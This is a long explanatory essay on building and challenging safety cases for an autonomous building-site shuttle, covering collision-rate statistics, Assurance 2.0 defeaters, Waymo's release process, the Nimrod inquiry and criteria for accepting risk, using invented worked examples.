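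Supervised trials on a working site include people and objects that no test designer would have thought of. However, the makers control very little in these trials, and if the supervisor stops the shuttle, nobody finds out whether it would have stopped by itself. The trial therefore measures the safety of the shuttle and supervisor together. The makers can replay the moment in a simulator, but then they depend on the simulator again.

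Developers sometimes report a falling number of such interventions as progress. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted trends to 51 months of interventions in Waymo's test cars and thought the forecasts could help plan tests. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), argues that extrapolating the trend isn't suitable for safety claims. One reason for caution is that a supervisor who has come to trust the shuttle intervenes less often, even if it has become no safer.

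### Estimating collisions from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, and extreme-value methods use them to estimate how often collisions will happen. Engineers designing sea walls use the same mathematics to estimate the highest water level in 100 years from ten years of measurements.

The team first needs a number that shows how close each encounter came to a collision. One choice is the braking an encounter required, divided by the most the vehicle could achieve. At 1, the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision by braking. The team picks a threshold u, keeps only the encounters above it and fits a curve to them, the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an encounter exceeds a higher value x is then:

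P(X > x) = ζ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of encounters above the threshold, σ describes how widely those encounters spread, and ξ (the shape) describes how quickly the most extreme values become rarer.

As an invented example, suppose the shuttles record 40,000 encounters without a collision, and 400 of them require more than half the available braking. Then ζ is 0.01 and u is 0.5. Suppose also that the fit gives σ = 0.05. If ξ is close to zero, the formula predicts a collision once in about 2.2 million encounters. If ξ is 0.1, it predicts one in about 102,000. If ξ is −0.1, no encounter can reach 1, so collisions are impossible. With only 400 near misses, the uncertainty in ξ is about 0.1 either way, so the data are consistent with all three predictions.

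Field data give the method some support. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* compared estimates from a 250,000 km field test with crash statistics for rear-end collisions and found the estimates reasonable. The result depends heavily on the measure used. In Åsljung's thesis, which used data from human drivers, measuring how close a driver came to the point where a collision is unavoidable worked better than measuring the time left before impact. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies the first of these measures, which is based on braking, to field data from Volvo cars and proposes a systematic way to choose the threshold.

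The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a human driver who follows other cars too closely, because a slightly worse moment becomes a crash. The shuttle's collisions may have a different cause. Its near misses involve people the detector finds late, but it never finds the worker with the plasterboard, so the shuttle's own records omit him. Even if a separate sensor recorded such encounters, they are so rare that they might barely affect the fitted curve.

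### Adding what engineers already believe

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the makers knew before the first test drive. Bayesian methods include this knowledge through a prior, which states how probable each possible collision rate seems before testing. Few engineers can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be far too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues develop for road vehicles, needs only a partial one. For example, the engineers might state only that they are 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most a tenth of the permitted rate. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

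In the simplest case, call the engineers' confidence θ, the low rate they believe in ε, and the permitted rate p. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After T kilometres without a collision, the probability that the vehicle meets its target is at least:

θ·e^(−εT) / (θ·e^(−εT) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pT))

With θ = 0.9, ε = p/10 and a target p of one collision per million km, the shuttles need to drive about 830,000 km to reach 95 per cent confidence, instead of 3 million. With θ = 0.5, they need about 3.3 million km. With θ = 0.95, they don't need to drive at all, because the engineers assumed 95 per cent confidence before testing.

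The saving therefore depends on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues expect a large benefit only when the design gives strong reasons, before road testing, to believe the system is safe. These reasons are most credible for simple parts, such as a speed limiter, and hardest to find for the detector. If the makers base their 90 per cent on simulator results, the conclusion they draw from the road test also depends on the simulator.

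The basic calculation assumes that each kilometre is an independent test. But the shuttles meet the same workers on the same paths every day, so a thousand safe encounters may be much the same encounter repeated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the result of one test affects the likely result of the next.

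### Matching tests to requirements

No single method provides enough evidence, so the makers have to combine several and show that together they cover every requirement. SACE's eighth and last stage covers this work. Hawkins and colleagues revised it in July 2026, changing the documents it calls for and the structure of its argument.

The team begins with a verification strategy, which explains how its activities together provide enough evidence. The team can use testing (including simulation), formal verification, or both. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and would always combine them with testing, because a proof covers only a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

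Next comes a verification plan, with each test and its required result. The plan has to justify the choice of tests in four respects: whether every safety requirement has a test, whether the tests cover the conditions of the operating domain and their combinations, whether they cover the operating scenarios, and whether they include enough rare but dangerous cases. It also has to explain why results from the track or simulator should hold on the real site. Part of the shuttle's plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

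| Requirement | Test | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at least 2.5 metres before a person in the path | 200 track runs with standing, crouching and lying dummies, on wet and dry surfaces, with a full load | Postures and objects that the team did not stage |
| Confirm 999 of 1,000 people by 15 metres | 3,000 encounters recorded on the site, with no misses | Whether the site will stay the same |
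| Pass containers at no more than 2.2 metres per second | A proof about the speed controller, then drives past real containers | Containers missing from the shuttle's map |
| Stay still after an impact | Track collisions with a dummy, some with the link to the supervisor cut | Impacts too light for the shuttle to detect |

The team then runs the tests and logs who did what and when, what went wrong, and how it was fixed. The log matters if someone repairs the shuttle halfway through the 200 track runs, because the earlier passes may not apply to the repaired shuttle. Where a result doesn't obviously show that the shuttle meets the requirement, the team has to explain how it does. Finally, the team argues that the shuttle passed the tests, that the tests were sufficient, and that the team carried them out in a trustworthy way.

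The team repeats this for components, subsystems and the whole vehicle. SACE doesn't specify how many tests are enough, and cites the lack of accepted standards for testing autonomous systems as one of the difficulties. Hodge and her co-authors, including Alexander, who also helped write SACE, say that it encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. The stage is therefore better for finding requirements that have no test than for deciding whether, for example, 200 track runs were enough.

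### What a software update does to earlier evidence

All the distances above apply to one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a claim about a version's reliability only if they were run on that version, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. Waymo's crash figures combine many releases. They show how its service has affected safety so far, but a fault in the latest release could go unnoticed among hundreds of millions of earlier miles. Waymo acknowledges that splitting the data by release would weaken the statistics.

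Ignoring all the old evidence seems wasteful after a small change. The makers can keep some of it if they can defend a limit on how much worse the update could be. Suppose they can show that the new version's collision rate is at most k times the old one's. Each old kilometre then counts as 1/k of a new one, and the zero-failure rule becomes:

T_new + T_old / k ≥ 3D

If the old version covered 3 million km without a collision and k is 2, those kilometres count as 1.5 million. The new version needs another 1.5 million to support a target of one collision per million km. If k is 10, it needs 2.7 million.

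To justify k, the makers could replay recorded encounters through both versions of the detector. If the new version detects everyone the old one did in 20,000 encounters, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it introduces fewer than one new miss in about 6,700 encounters. With one encounter per kilometre (another invented figure), the target allows one collision in a million encounters. If every new miss led to a collision, the makers could not rule out a collision rate about 150 times the target. The replay is also less realistic whenever the new version would have braked earlier, because the shuttle would then have recorded different images.

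A low value of k therefore has to come mainly from the design. A low value is easier to defend when the update changes only the choice of routes and leaves the detector, the checker and the speed limits the same. Even then, new routes may take the shuttle past more people. After retraining the detector, the makers have little basis for any particular value. If they retrain it every month, their ten shuttles drive about 30,000 km with each version. If the distance driven with older versions doesn't count, a month without a collision only supports a claim of at most one collision per 10,000 km, a hundredth of the distance they need.

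## How is a safety case built, and how is it challenged?

The shuttle's makers have requirements, test logs, a proof about the speed controller and a list of things they couldn't show. A safety case explains why, given all this, it is reasonable to let the shuttle drive among building workers. The case is written down so that people who did not build the shuttle can look for weak points in the reasoning.

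### A small case for the shuttle

"The shuttle stops for pedestrians" is too vague to support or refute. The makers first turn it into a statement that evidence could contradict, then work down to claims they can test. With invented figures, a fragment of the case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For at least 998 of every 1,000 people in its path, the shuttle stops at least 2.5 metres before reaching them |
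| Context | One fenced building site; level paths, dry or wet; daylight without fog; a top speed of 5 metres per second |
| Strategy | Divide the claim into confirming the person and stopping |
| First subclaim | The detector confirms at least 999 of every 1,000 people by 15 metres |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters recorded on the site, with no misses |
| Second subclaim | After a confirmation, the shuttle stops within 12.5 metres at least 999 times in 1,000 |
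| Evidence | 3,000 stops from full speed on wet paths with a full load, none longer than 12.5 metres |
| Assumption | People in the path stand still or step aside |

The context states where and when the claim applies, and the strategy explains how the makers divided it into smaller claims. An assumption is something they rely on without supporting it. Assumptions are easy to overlook. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a component that finds workers by infrared camera, which works only if their body heat shows through their clothes. A manufacturer who has written down this assumption can restrict what people wear on the site.

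The reasoning needs checking as well as the evidence. Each subclaim allows one failure in 1,000, so together they allow two, which is why the main claim is for 998 successes in 1,000 rather than 999. The fragment may also leave out a way the system could fail. For example, if a test engineer started each of the 3,000 stops by pressing a button, nobody has tested whether the detector's confirmation reaches the brakes.

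### Two ways of drawing the argument

A full case can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has separate symbols for goals (the claims), strategies, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. The table above follows GSN closely.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name. An assumption is a claim without support, and context goes into the claims or the accompanying text. The writer uses an argument node between a claim and its subclaims to explain why the subclaims justify the claim. The conditions under which a case applies are therefore easier to see in GSN, while the reason for each step is more prominent in CAE.

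The choice between GSN and CAE matters less than how engineers use the diagram. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that the same can be true of CAE. Engineers sometimes draw the diagram only to document decisions they have already made. By then, changing the design to close a gap in the argument is expensive.

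### What templates can and can't do

Few teams write a safety case from scratch. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard wrote for Dstl, covers safety requirements, hazard analysis, runtime monitors, learned sensors and changes after deployment. Bloomfield and colleagues had two machines in mind, and one of them, an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over reasonably well-managed ground, resembles the shuttle. They describe the templates as scaffolding for the user's own thinking, unlike a legal form for a will, where the user only fills in the details.

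The requirements template divides its main claim into three: the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The shuttle's 15-metre requirement is well defined, but on its own it leaves the set incomplete because it doesn't protect someone who steps out from behind a container. A team working through the completeness claim has a good chance of noticing this gap. The template also lists likely doubts and possible answers.

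The same structure can hide a poor fit. Bloomfield and his co-authors left the interaction between people, AI and other software largely to future work, so if the shuttle depends on a remote supervisor, its makers could complete every branch without showing that the supervisor can react in time. The diagrams also often omit the side-claims, which state why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. Bloomfield and his co-authors omit them for brevity and warn that a real case needs them, but a team that copies a diagram unchanged could leave them out too.

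A reviewer can check whether a safety case is too generic by replacing the shuttle's name with another machine's. For example, "The hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios" could equally describe a surveillance drone. If a whole branch of the argument still makes sense after the swap, the team probably hasn't yet written anything in it that is specific to the shuttle.

Chen and colleagues, from Warwick University and the self-driving company Wayve, object that the templates lack an overall scheme for finding omissions, and propose one. Their scheme divides a vehicle's life into three phases, which are requirements, verification and validation, and use after deployment. They break each phase into steps and examine every step under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The "people" heading would prompt the shuttle's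 makers to write about the supervisor, but someone would still have to check whether their claims were true.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing conventional safety cases struggle with autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. Their later paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), summarises the current version of the method.

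The method builds on CAE but permits only five kinds of step. A writer can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate a value, or attach evidence. In each step, the subclaims should normally guarantee the claim above them, and a side-claim states the conditions under which they do. For the shuttle, the side-claim would be that it can fail only by not confirming a person or by not stopping after a confirmation, and that the two limits add up to no more than two in 1,000. A reviewer can challenge this side-claim without disputing the makers' measurements.

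A safety case needs to state both what the team measured and what it wants to conclude from the measurement. For example, the team may have measured 3,000 encounters without a miss and want to conclude that the detector confirms at least 999 of every 1,000 people. The step from measurement to conclusion depends on a theory and its conditions. Here the theory is the statistics of tests without failures, and one of its conditions is that the site doesn't change.

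Bloomfield and Rushby also want to know whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One of the measures they use compares the two probabilities:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Let the claim C be "the detector finds workers carrying large sheets" and the evidence E be the 3,000 encounters without a miss. Suppose, as before, that one encounter in 10,000 involves such a worker. Even a detector that always missed such workers would have a 74 per cent chance of producing the same clean record, so the ratio inside the brackets can't exceed about 1.35, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the evidence was worthless. The record supports the claim about people in general, but it is almost no evidence about workers carrying large sheets.

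The best-known part of the method is the search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The team adds each defeater to the case and tries to refute it. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see the doubt has already been considered. A finished case may contain unrefuted defeaters only if the team has identified them as residual risks, and the team must eliminate any residual risk that is not negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard indefeasibility, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

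### Two doubts about the shuttle

A reviewer walks round the site and finds the path to the tool store slopes down at 5 per cent. On a wet day, the shuttle needs about 19 metres to stop there from full speed, so it would hit a person whose presence it confirmed at 15 metres. This finding is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false.

The makers close the sloping path to the shuttle with steel posts set too close together for it to pass, and workers carry the tools the rest of the way. The makers decide against a lower speed on the slope because they would then have to show that the shuttle always slows down before reaching it. A survey shows that the other paths are level. The posts and the survey answer the defeater for as long as the posts stay up and nobody opens a new route, and the makers add both conditions to the case as assumptions.

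Another reviewer points out that the 3,000 encounters may not have included anyone carrying plasterboard. This is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The makers stage 300 encounters with workers carrying plasterboard, and the detector misses 40 (both figures are invented). Before the interior work begins, one encounter in 10,000 involves such a worker, which adds only one miss per 75,000 encounters. Once it begins, the proportion rises to one in 100, which adds about 1.3 misses per 1,000 encounters. The first subclaim is then false, even if the detector finds everyone else.

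Retraining the detector with pictures of plasterboard may help, but the reviewer will then ask about doors and rolls of insulation. The makers could add the lidar checker, which brakes for any solid object, but that would need a new argument, including about whether the checker detects people lying in ruts. Or they could limit the claim to the months before the interior work starts. Until they do one of these, the defeater stands. They can't dismiss the risk as negligible, because they know roughly when it will exceed their own limit.

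Whether a safety case seems indefeasible depends on who examines it. Before anyone thought of the plasterboard, the makers could honestly have reported that no doubts remained. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, and a review process that includes independent and varied opinions. These make it more likely that someone will raise an overlooked doubt like the plasterboard, but no procedure can guarantee it.

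### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published its approach to building a safety case, though not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo evaluates its cars by several methods, each with a criterion that the cars must meet. The case must show that each criterion is reasonable and that each method provides credible evidence that the cars meet its criterion.

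One method examines how the software responds to conflicts started by other road users, and compares its responses with those of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. The first subclaim must justify this choice of driver, and the second must show that the results can be trusted. Because the method covers only these conflicts, other methods must cover the dangers that Waymo's own cars create.

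Waymo writes the argument in tables, without diagrams. Each table sets out the context, the argument and the evidence, and has a column for limitations and one for counter-arguments, where the writers record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Favarò and colleagues added these two columns in response to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who had criticised tree-shaped arguments for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence.

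The columns are useful, but they require less than Assurance 2.0 does. The counter-arguments column lists only objections that Waymo has already rejected. Any objection that Waymo has not rejected has to go under limitations, where it may look less urgent than it is.

A later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists twelve criteria that form the branches of the case. Some concern performance, such as predicted collision rates and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses. Waymo combines the results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet add up all the risks numerically. The paper gives no targets. To reduce bias, Waymo divides the work among people inside the company. Safety specialists who did not develop the methods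 write the case, the methods' owners check that it describes the methods correctly, and another independent reviewer looks for bias.

Waymo (2025) reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety-case programme by reviewing policies and interviewing staff, and had confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. Such an audit can show that Waymo follows a sound procedure, but not that its conclusions are right. In February 2026 Waymo mentioned an independent audit of its safety efforts in testimony to a US Senate committee. According to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026), federal agencies were then investigating a collision with a child near a school and cars that had driven past school buses.

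In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The 2025 paper had used the expansion to freeways as an example of a change that calls for further readiness reviews. Readers can't tell from the two papers whether the safety case listed freeway construction zones as a limitation, addressed them incorrectly, or left them out, and each of these would need a different remedy.

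### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

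BAE Systems drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the defence ministry's project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity there had been to find the flaw. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the work became an exercise in filling in forms. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly.

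A stricter notation would have helped only partly. Under Assurance 2.0, each open hazard would have remained as an unfinished branch or an unrefuted defeater, and the team could not have called the case complete. But a method can't ensure that a company discloses its unfinished branches or that an adviser reads them. All three organisations also assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, so they provided much less independent checking than their number suggests.

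### Bias, scores and cost

The Nimrod case closely fits Leveson's criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Defenders of safety cases largely accept this. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and their defeaters and counter-cases are meant to counteract both. But a team can still choose defeaters that it knows how to refute, and the reviewer who found the slope was useful because he inspected the site.

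Some researchers give each claim a confidence score and use the scores to calculate confidence in the whole case. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true, and the team is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole case is 36 per cent. If they all depend on one question, such as whether the site records are representative, it could be as high as 95 per cent. The team rarely knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the scores are often judgements themselves, like the degree of trust used earlier to adjust the detector's recall.

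Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for scoring confidence in 2017. They showed that the methods could produce implausible results, and knew of little evidence that any of them would give safety engineers trustworthy answers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the ways of calculating confidence in a whole case fairly weak, and useful mainly for matching effort to risk. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also holds that no single measurement can express confidence.

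Without a score, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and finds that the method provides no threshold for the weight of evidence, so practitioners have to propose their own. Two competent teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the shuttle from the same test logs.

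The most practical objection is the time and money a safety case takes. Chen and her co-authors report that conventional assurance takes so much of both that people see it as slowing innovation. If the shuttle's makers retrain the detector every month, someone has to find every claim that depended on the old version and decide whether it still holds. The Warwick team uses tools that draw the diagrams from spreadsheets, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe software that checks claims for contradictions. Such tools save time, but they also make it easier to produce a long case that nobody has thought through.

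### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases improve safety. Serious accidents are rare, and no regulator has run a randomized trial of safety cases across an industry. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a new regulator, so later improvements cannot be credited to safety cases alone.

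Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern civil aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. But aviation regulators have relied mainly on detailed software standards, so this record supports disciplined engineering in general more than safety cases in particular.

Research on the newer methods has mostly examined whether engineers can use them. When Bloomfield and his co-authors published their templates, they had held two workshops and received favourable comments, but had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle. Chen and her co-authors present a case study, which can show that their scheme works as a way of organising an argument. Neither the workshops nor the case study can show that the resulting vehicles hurt fewer people. Evidence that searching for defeaters reduces injuries is also missing, and Chen and her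 co-authors list the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses how to describe and manage defeaters.

The best reply to the lack of accident data is that following a safety standard also depends on an argument. Adler and Klaes point out that an engineer who follows a standard relies on its writers' reasons for thinking the required steps make a machine safe, and those reasons are usually unwritten. One of them is the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple. A learned detector in a busy work yard breaks that assumption, but an auditor could confirm that every requirement is met without noticing. A written argument at least gives the auditor a chance to find the problem.

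Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people responsible for the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the belief that safety was already established. For the shuttle, the case could be a few pages long and cover the worker and his plasterboard on the first page.

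## Who decides that the system is safe enough, and what keeps that decision valid?

The makers' safety case describes the risk from the shuttle, including the risk to the worker with his plasterboard. Someone still has to decide whether to accept that risk. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, separates the test result, the judgement of how far to trust the evidence, and the decision to deploy. Even complete test results can't settle that decision, because they don't show how much risk is tolerable, or for how long.

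### Who should own the remaining risk?

The person who accepts the risk should be able to refuse the shuttle, pay for more protection and answer for any injuries it causes. On the building site, that could be a named director of the construction company. The workers bear the risk without controlling it, so the director should hear from them.

The makers have to show the director which version of the shuttle the case covers and in what conditions. They also have to show each remaining risk, who is exposed to it, how uncertain the estimate is, and which further measures they considered and rejected. A true report that the shuttle passed its planned tests could still leave out how often the detector misses people carrying plasterboard.

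An independent assessor should check the case and report directly to the director. The makers know the shuttle best, but they have a delivery date to meet and would be checking their own work. The assessor shouldn't also decide whether the shuttle is safe enough, because anyone who has to weigh the building schedule against the risk will be tempted to understate the risk. *R-BED* records how independent each piece of evidence is, so the director could see which results come only from the makers.

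Using separate organisations doesn't guarantee independent checking, as the Nimrod case showed. The assessor needs access to the site and the raw test logs, and a fee that doesn't depend on the assessment's outcome. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) raises a similar concern about the draft of the European Union's AI Act, and calls for stronger institutional safeguards where assessments rest on a provider's internal checks.

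### Four criteria for "safe enough"

SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", but Hawkins and colleagues warn against simply comparing an autonomous machine with its conventional equivalent, because people may tolerate different levels of risk from the two. Four criteria for sufficient safety are common.

British safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

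GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "at least as good overall", compares a new system with the one it replaces. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) states it more strictly, requiring the new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing systems.

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested capping an individual's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

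Positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm on average than human drivers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* writes this as an inequality that must hold at each level of injury x:

k · λ(x, system) < λ(x, human)

Here λ is the average frequency of injuries, and setting the factor k above 1 adds a margin. A system that prevents many bruises but causes more deaths therefore fails. BMW's engineers leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. The human figure must also leave out such collisions, or the comparison will favour the system.

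| Criterion | The shuttle passes if | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth | A high risk that nobody can reduce affordably |
| GAMAB | It is at least as safe overall as the system it replaces | A dangerous predecessor |
| Fixed ceiling | Nobody's yearly risk exceeds the limit | Cheap improvements that nobody made |
| Positive risk balance | Injuries at every level are rarer than with human drivers | A group whose risk has risen |

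According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The review finds that the rules leave unclear how to treat anything beyond net accident statistics. This gap seems to include how risk is spread between groups.

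### When the average improves and one group is worse off

Suppose 200 people work on the site, and a truck with a human driver gives each of them a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed in a year. (All the figures in this example are invented, apart from the official limit for workers.) The expected number of deaths is:

200 × 1/20,000 = 0.010 a year

The shuttle reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000 for 190 of them. The other ten carry plasterboard, and their risk rises to 1 in 5,000:

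190 × 1/100,000 + 10 × 1/5,000 = 0.0039 a year

Expected deaths fall by 61 per cent. If injuries fall too, the shuttle has a positive risk balance, although the risk to the ten workers has quadrupled.

The official limit of 1 in 1,000 covers all the dangers of a job, so the director allots a tenth of it, or 1 in 10,000, to the shuttle. The ten workers' risk is twice that, and the shuttle fails. It would have passed if the director had applied the whole limit to the shuttle. The result therefore depends as much on how a company divides the limit as on the limit itself.

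The two criteria can also conflict in the other direction. If the shuttle replaced handcarts that had never killed anyone, a risk of 1 in 100,000 for every worker would be well below the ceiling but would still make the site more dangerous than before.

Under ALARP, the director should look for a remedy. Suppose a lidar checker would prevent nine in ten deaths among the people carrying boards. Over three years it would prevent 0.0054 deaths, worth £10,800 if the company values preventing one death at £2 million. The checker costs £20,000, nearly twice as much. British law sets no exact ratio, but it would be hard to call twice the benefit a grossly disproportionate cost, so the director should probably buy the checker. The ten workers' risk then falls to 1 in 50,000, and everyone is safer than with the truck.

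No site will run long enough to measure such small risks directly, so the makers have to calculate them from the number of encounters, the detector's miss rate and the chance that a collision is fatal. The director should therefore ask whether the shuttle still meets the safety target at the pessimistic end of each estimate.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready. Favarò and colleagues describe the company's own process, which has three tiers. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets before an evaluation begins. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers reviews the proposals, and a Safety Board approves them. Setting the targets first makes it harder to choose ones that the new software happens to meet. After the evaluation, the owners report on the release,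 the committee drafts a recommendation and the Board decides.

The Board also decides how to deploy the release. It can exclude a new condition, such as denser fog, or release the software to part of the fleet first. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

A mileage cap limits how many people the fleet is likely to hurt, but it doesn't make any single encounter with a shuttle safer. Suppose the evidence about the shuttle only supports a claim of at most one collision per 10,000 km. Capping the fleet at 2,000 km keeps the expected number of collisions to at most 0.2, but a worker who steps in front of a shuttle is in as much danger as before.

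No single criterion outranks the others, and a failure on one rarely settles the decision, although single events have blocked whole deployments. If a risk remains above "very low" after mitigation, someone must review and approve it individually, and the company tracks it against a deadline. But all three tiers are inside the company that profits from a release, and without published targets, outsiders can judge the procedure but not how much risk the Board accepts. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on minimum benchmarks.

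### Accepting the shuttle in stages

The director doesn't have to choose between the whole site and nothing. A staged acceptance might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Limits | Evidence needed to move on | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One level path at 2.5 metres per second, with an attendant | 3,000 encounters in which the shuttle confirms everyone by 15 metres | Any contact with a person |
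| 2 | All level paths at 5 metres per second, until interior work begins | A working lidar checker and 3,000 staged encounters with large objects, without a failure to stop in time | Any contact; a rise in late confirmations; the first delivery of plasterboard |
| 3 | The same paths and speed during interior work | None, because no wider stage is planned | Any contact; a rise in late confirmations; a new path or type of load |

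Evidence from the slow stage has to meet the requirements of the fast stage. At 2.5 metres per second, the shuttle can confirm someone at 8 metres and stop comfortably, but at full speed on a wet path it would hit that person. Driving slowly also gives the camera twice as many images per metre travelled, which makes confirmation easier. The makers should therefore check the distance of every confirmation against the 15-metre limit, and replay the recordings with every second image removed.

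The director should set the grounds for withdrawal before the first run, because once the site depends on the shuttle for its tools, stopping it will delay the work and people will find reasons to call a late confirmation a one-off. A sensible rule is that any worker may stop the shuttle but only the director may let it restart.

California has widened Waymo's operating area in steps like these. In one filing, Waymo revised its passenger safety plan for the expansion and attached a map of the operating domain that the state's vehicle regulator had approved in March 2025. A later filing includes a map of an amended domain, approved that November. Staging also lets a regulator withdraw part of a permission, as California did when it ordered Waymo off freeways in 2026.

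### What happens when something changes?

The director accepted one configuration, meaning particular versions of the software, network, camera, brakes and site map. Without version control, nobody can tell whether the shuttle now on the path has the same configuration as the one the makers tested.

Srivastava proposes recording three things with each piece of evidence: the exact configuration behind it, an expiry date and the components it depends on. After a change, only the evidence that depends on the changed part lapses. If the makers retrain the detector, the 3,000 recorded encounters no longer count as evidence, but the 3,000 stops from full speed still do. New tyres have the opposite effect. The expiry date covers changes that no engineer makes, such as the start of interior work.

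This saves a lot of repeated testing, but only if the makers know what depends on what. Suppose the retrained network needs more computing time and shares a computer with the braking program. The brakes may now act after 0.7 seconds, and the old stopping tests no longer apply. If nobody recorded the shared computer as a dependency, the register will still show those tests as valid. An impact analysis should therefore look for unexpected connections, and a few complete stops after every update would check its conclusions with little effort. Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

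Someone also has to decide which changes need new approval. If the makers decide alone, they have a reason to call each monthly retraining minor. The director could require new approval for any retraining of the detector.

### Indicators that can show a claim has failed

Field monitoring is most useful when each measurement can disprove a particular claim in the safety case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using deployment to check whether the cars meet the metrics on which the company based its approval. "Kilometres without a collision" is a weak indicator for the shuttle, because collisions should be so rare that the figure will look good for months even if the detector gets worse.

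Late confirmations give a faster warning. The case claims that the shuttle confirms 999 of every 1,000 people by 15 metres. If ten shuttles together have about 1,000 encounters a day, the makers could investigate whenever four or more confirmations in a day come too late or never come. Assuming that the failures are independent:

| Late or missing confirmations | Chance of an alarm each day |
|---|---|
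| 1 in 1,000, exactly at the limit | 2% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 73% |

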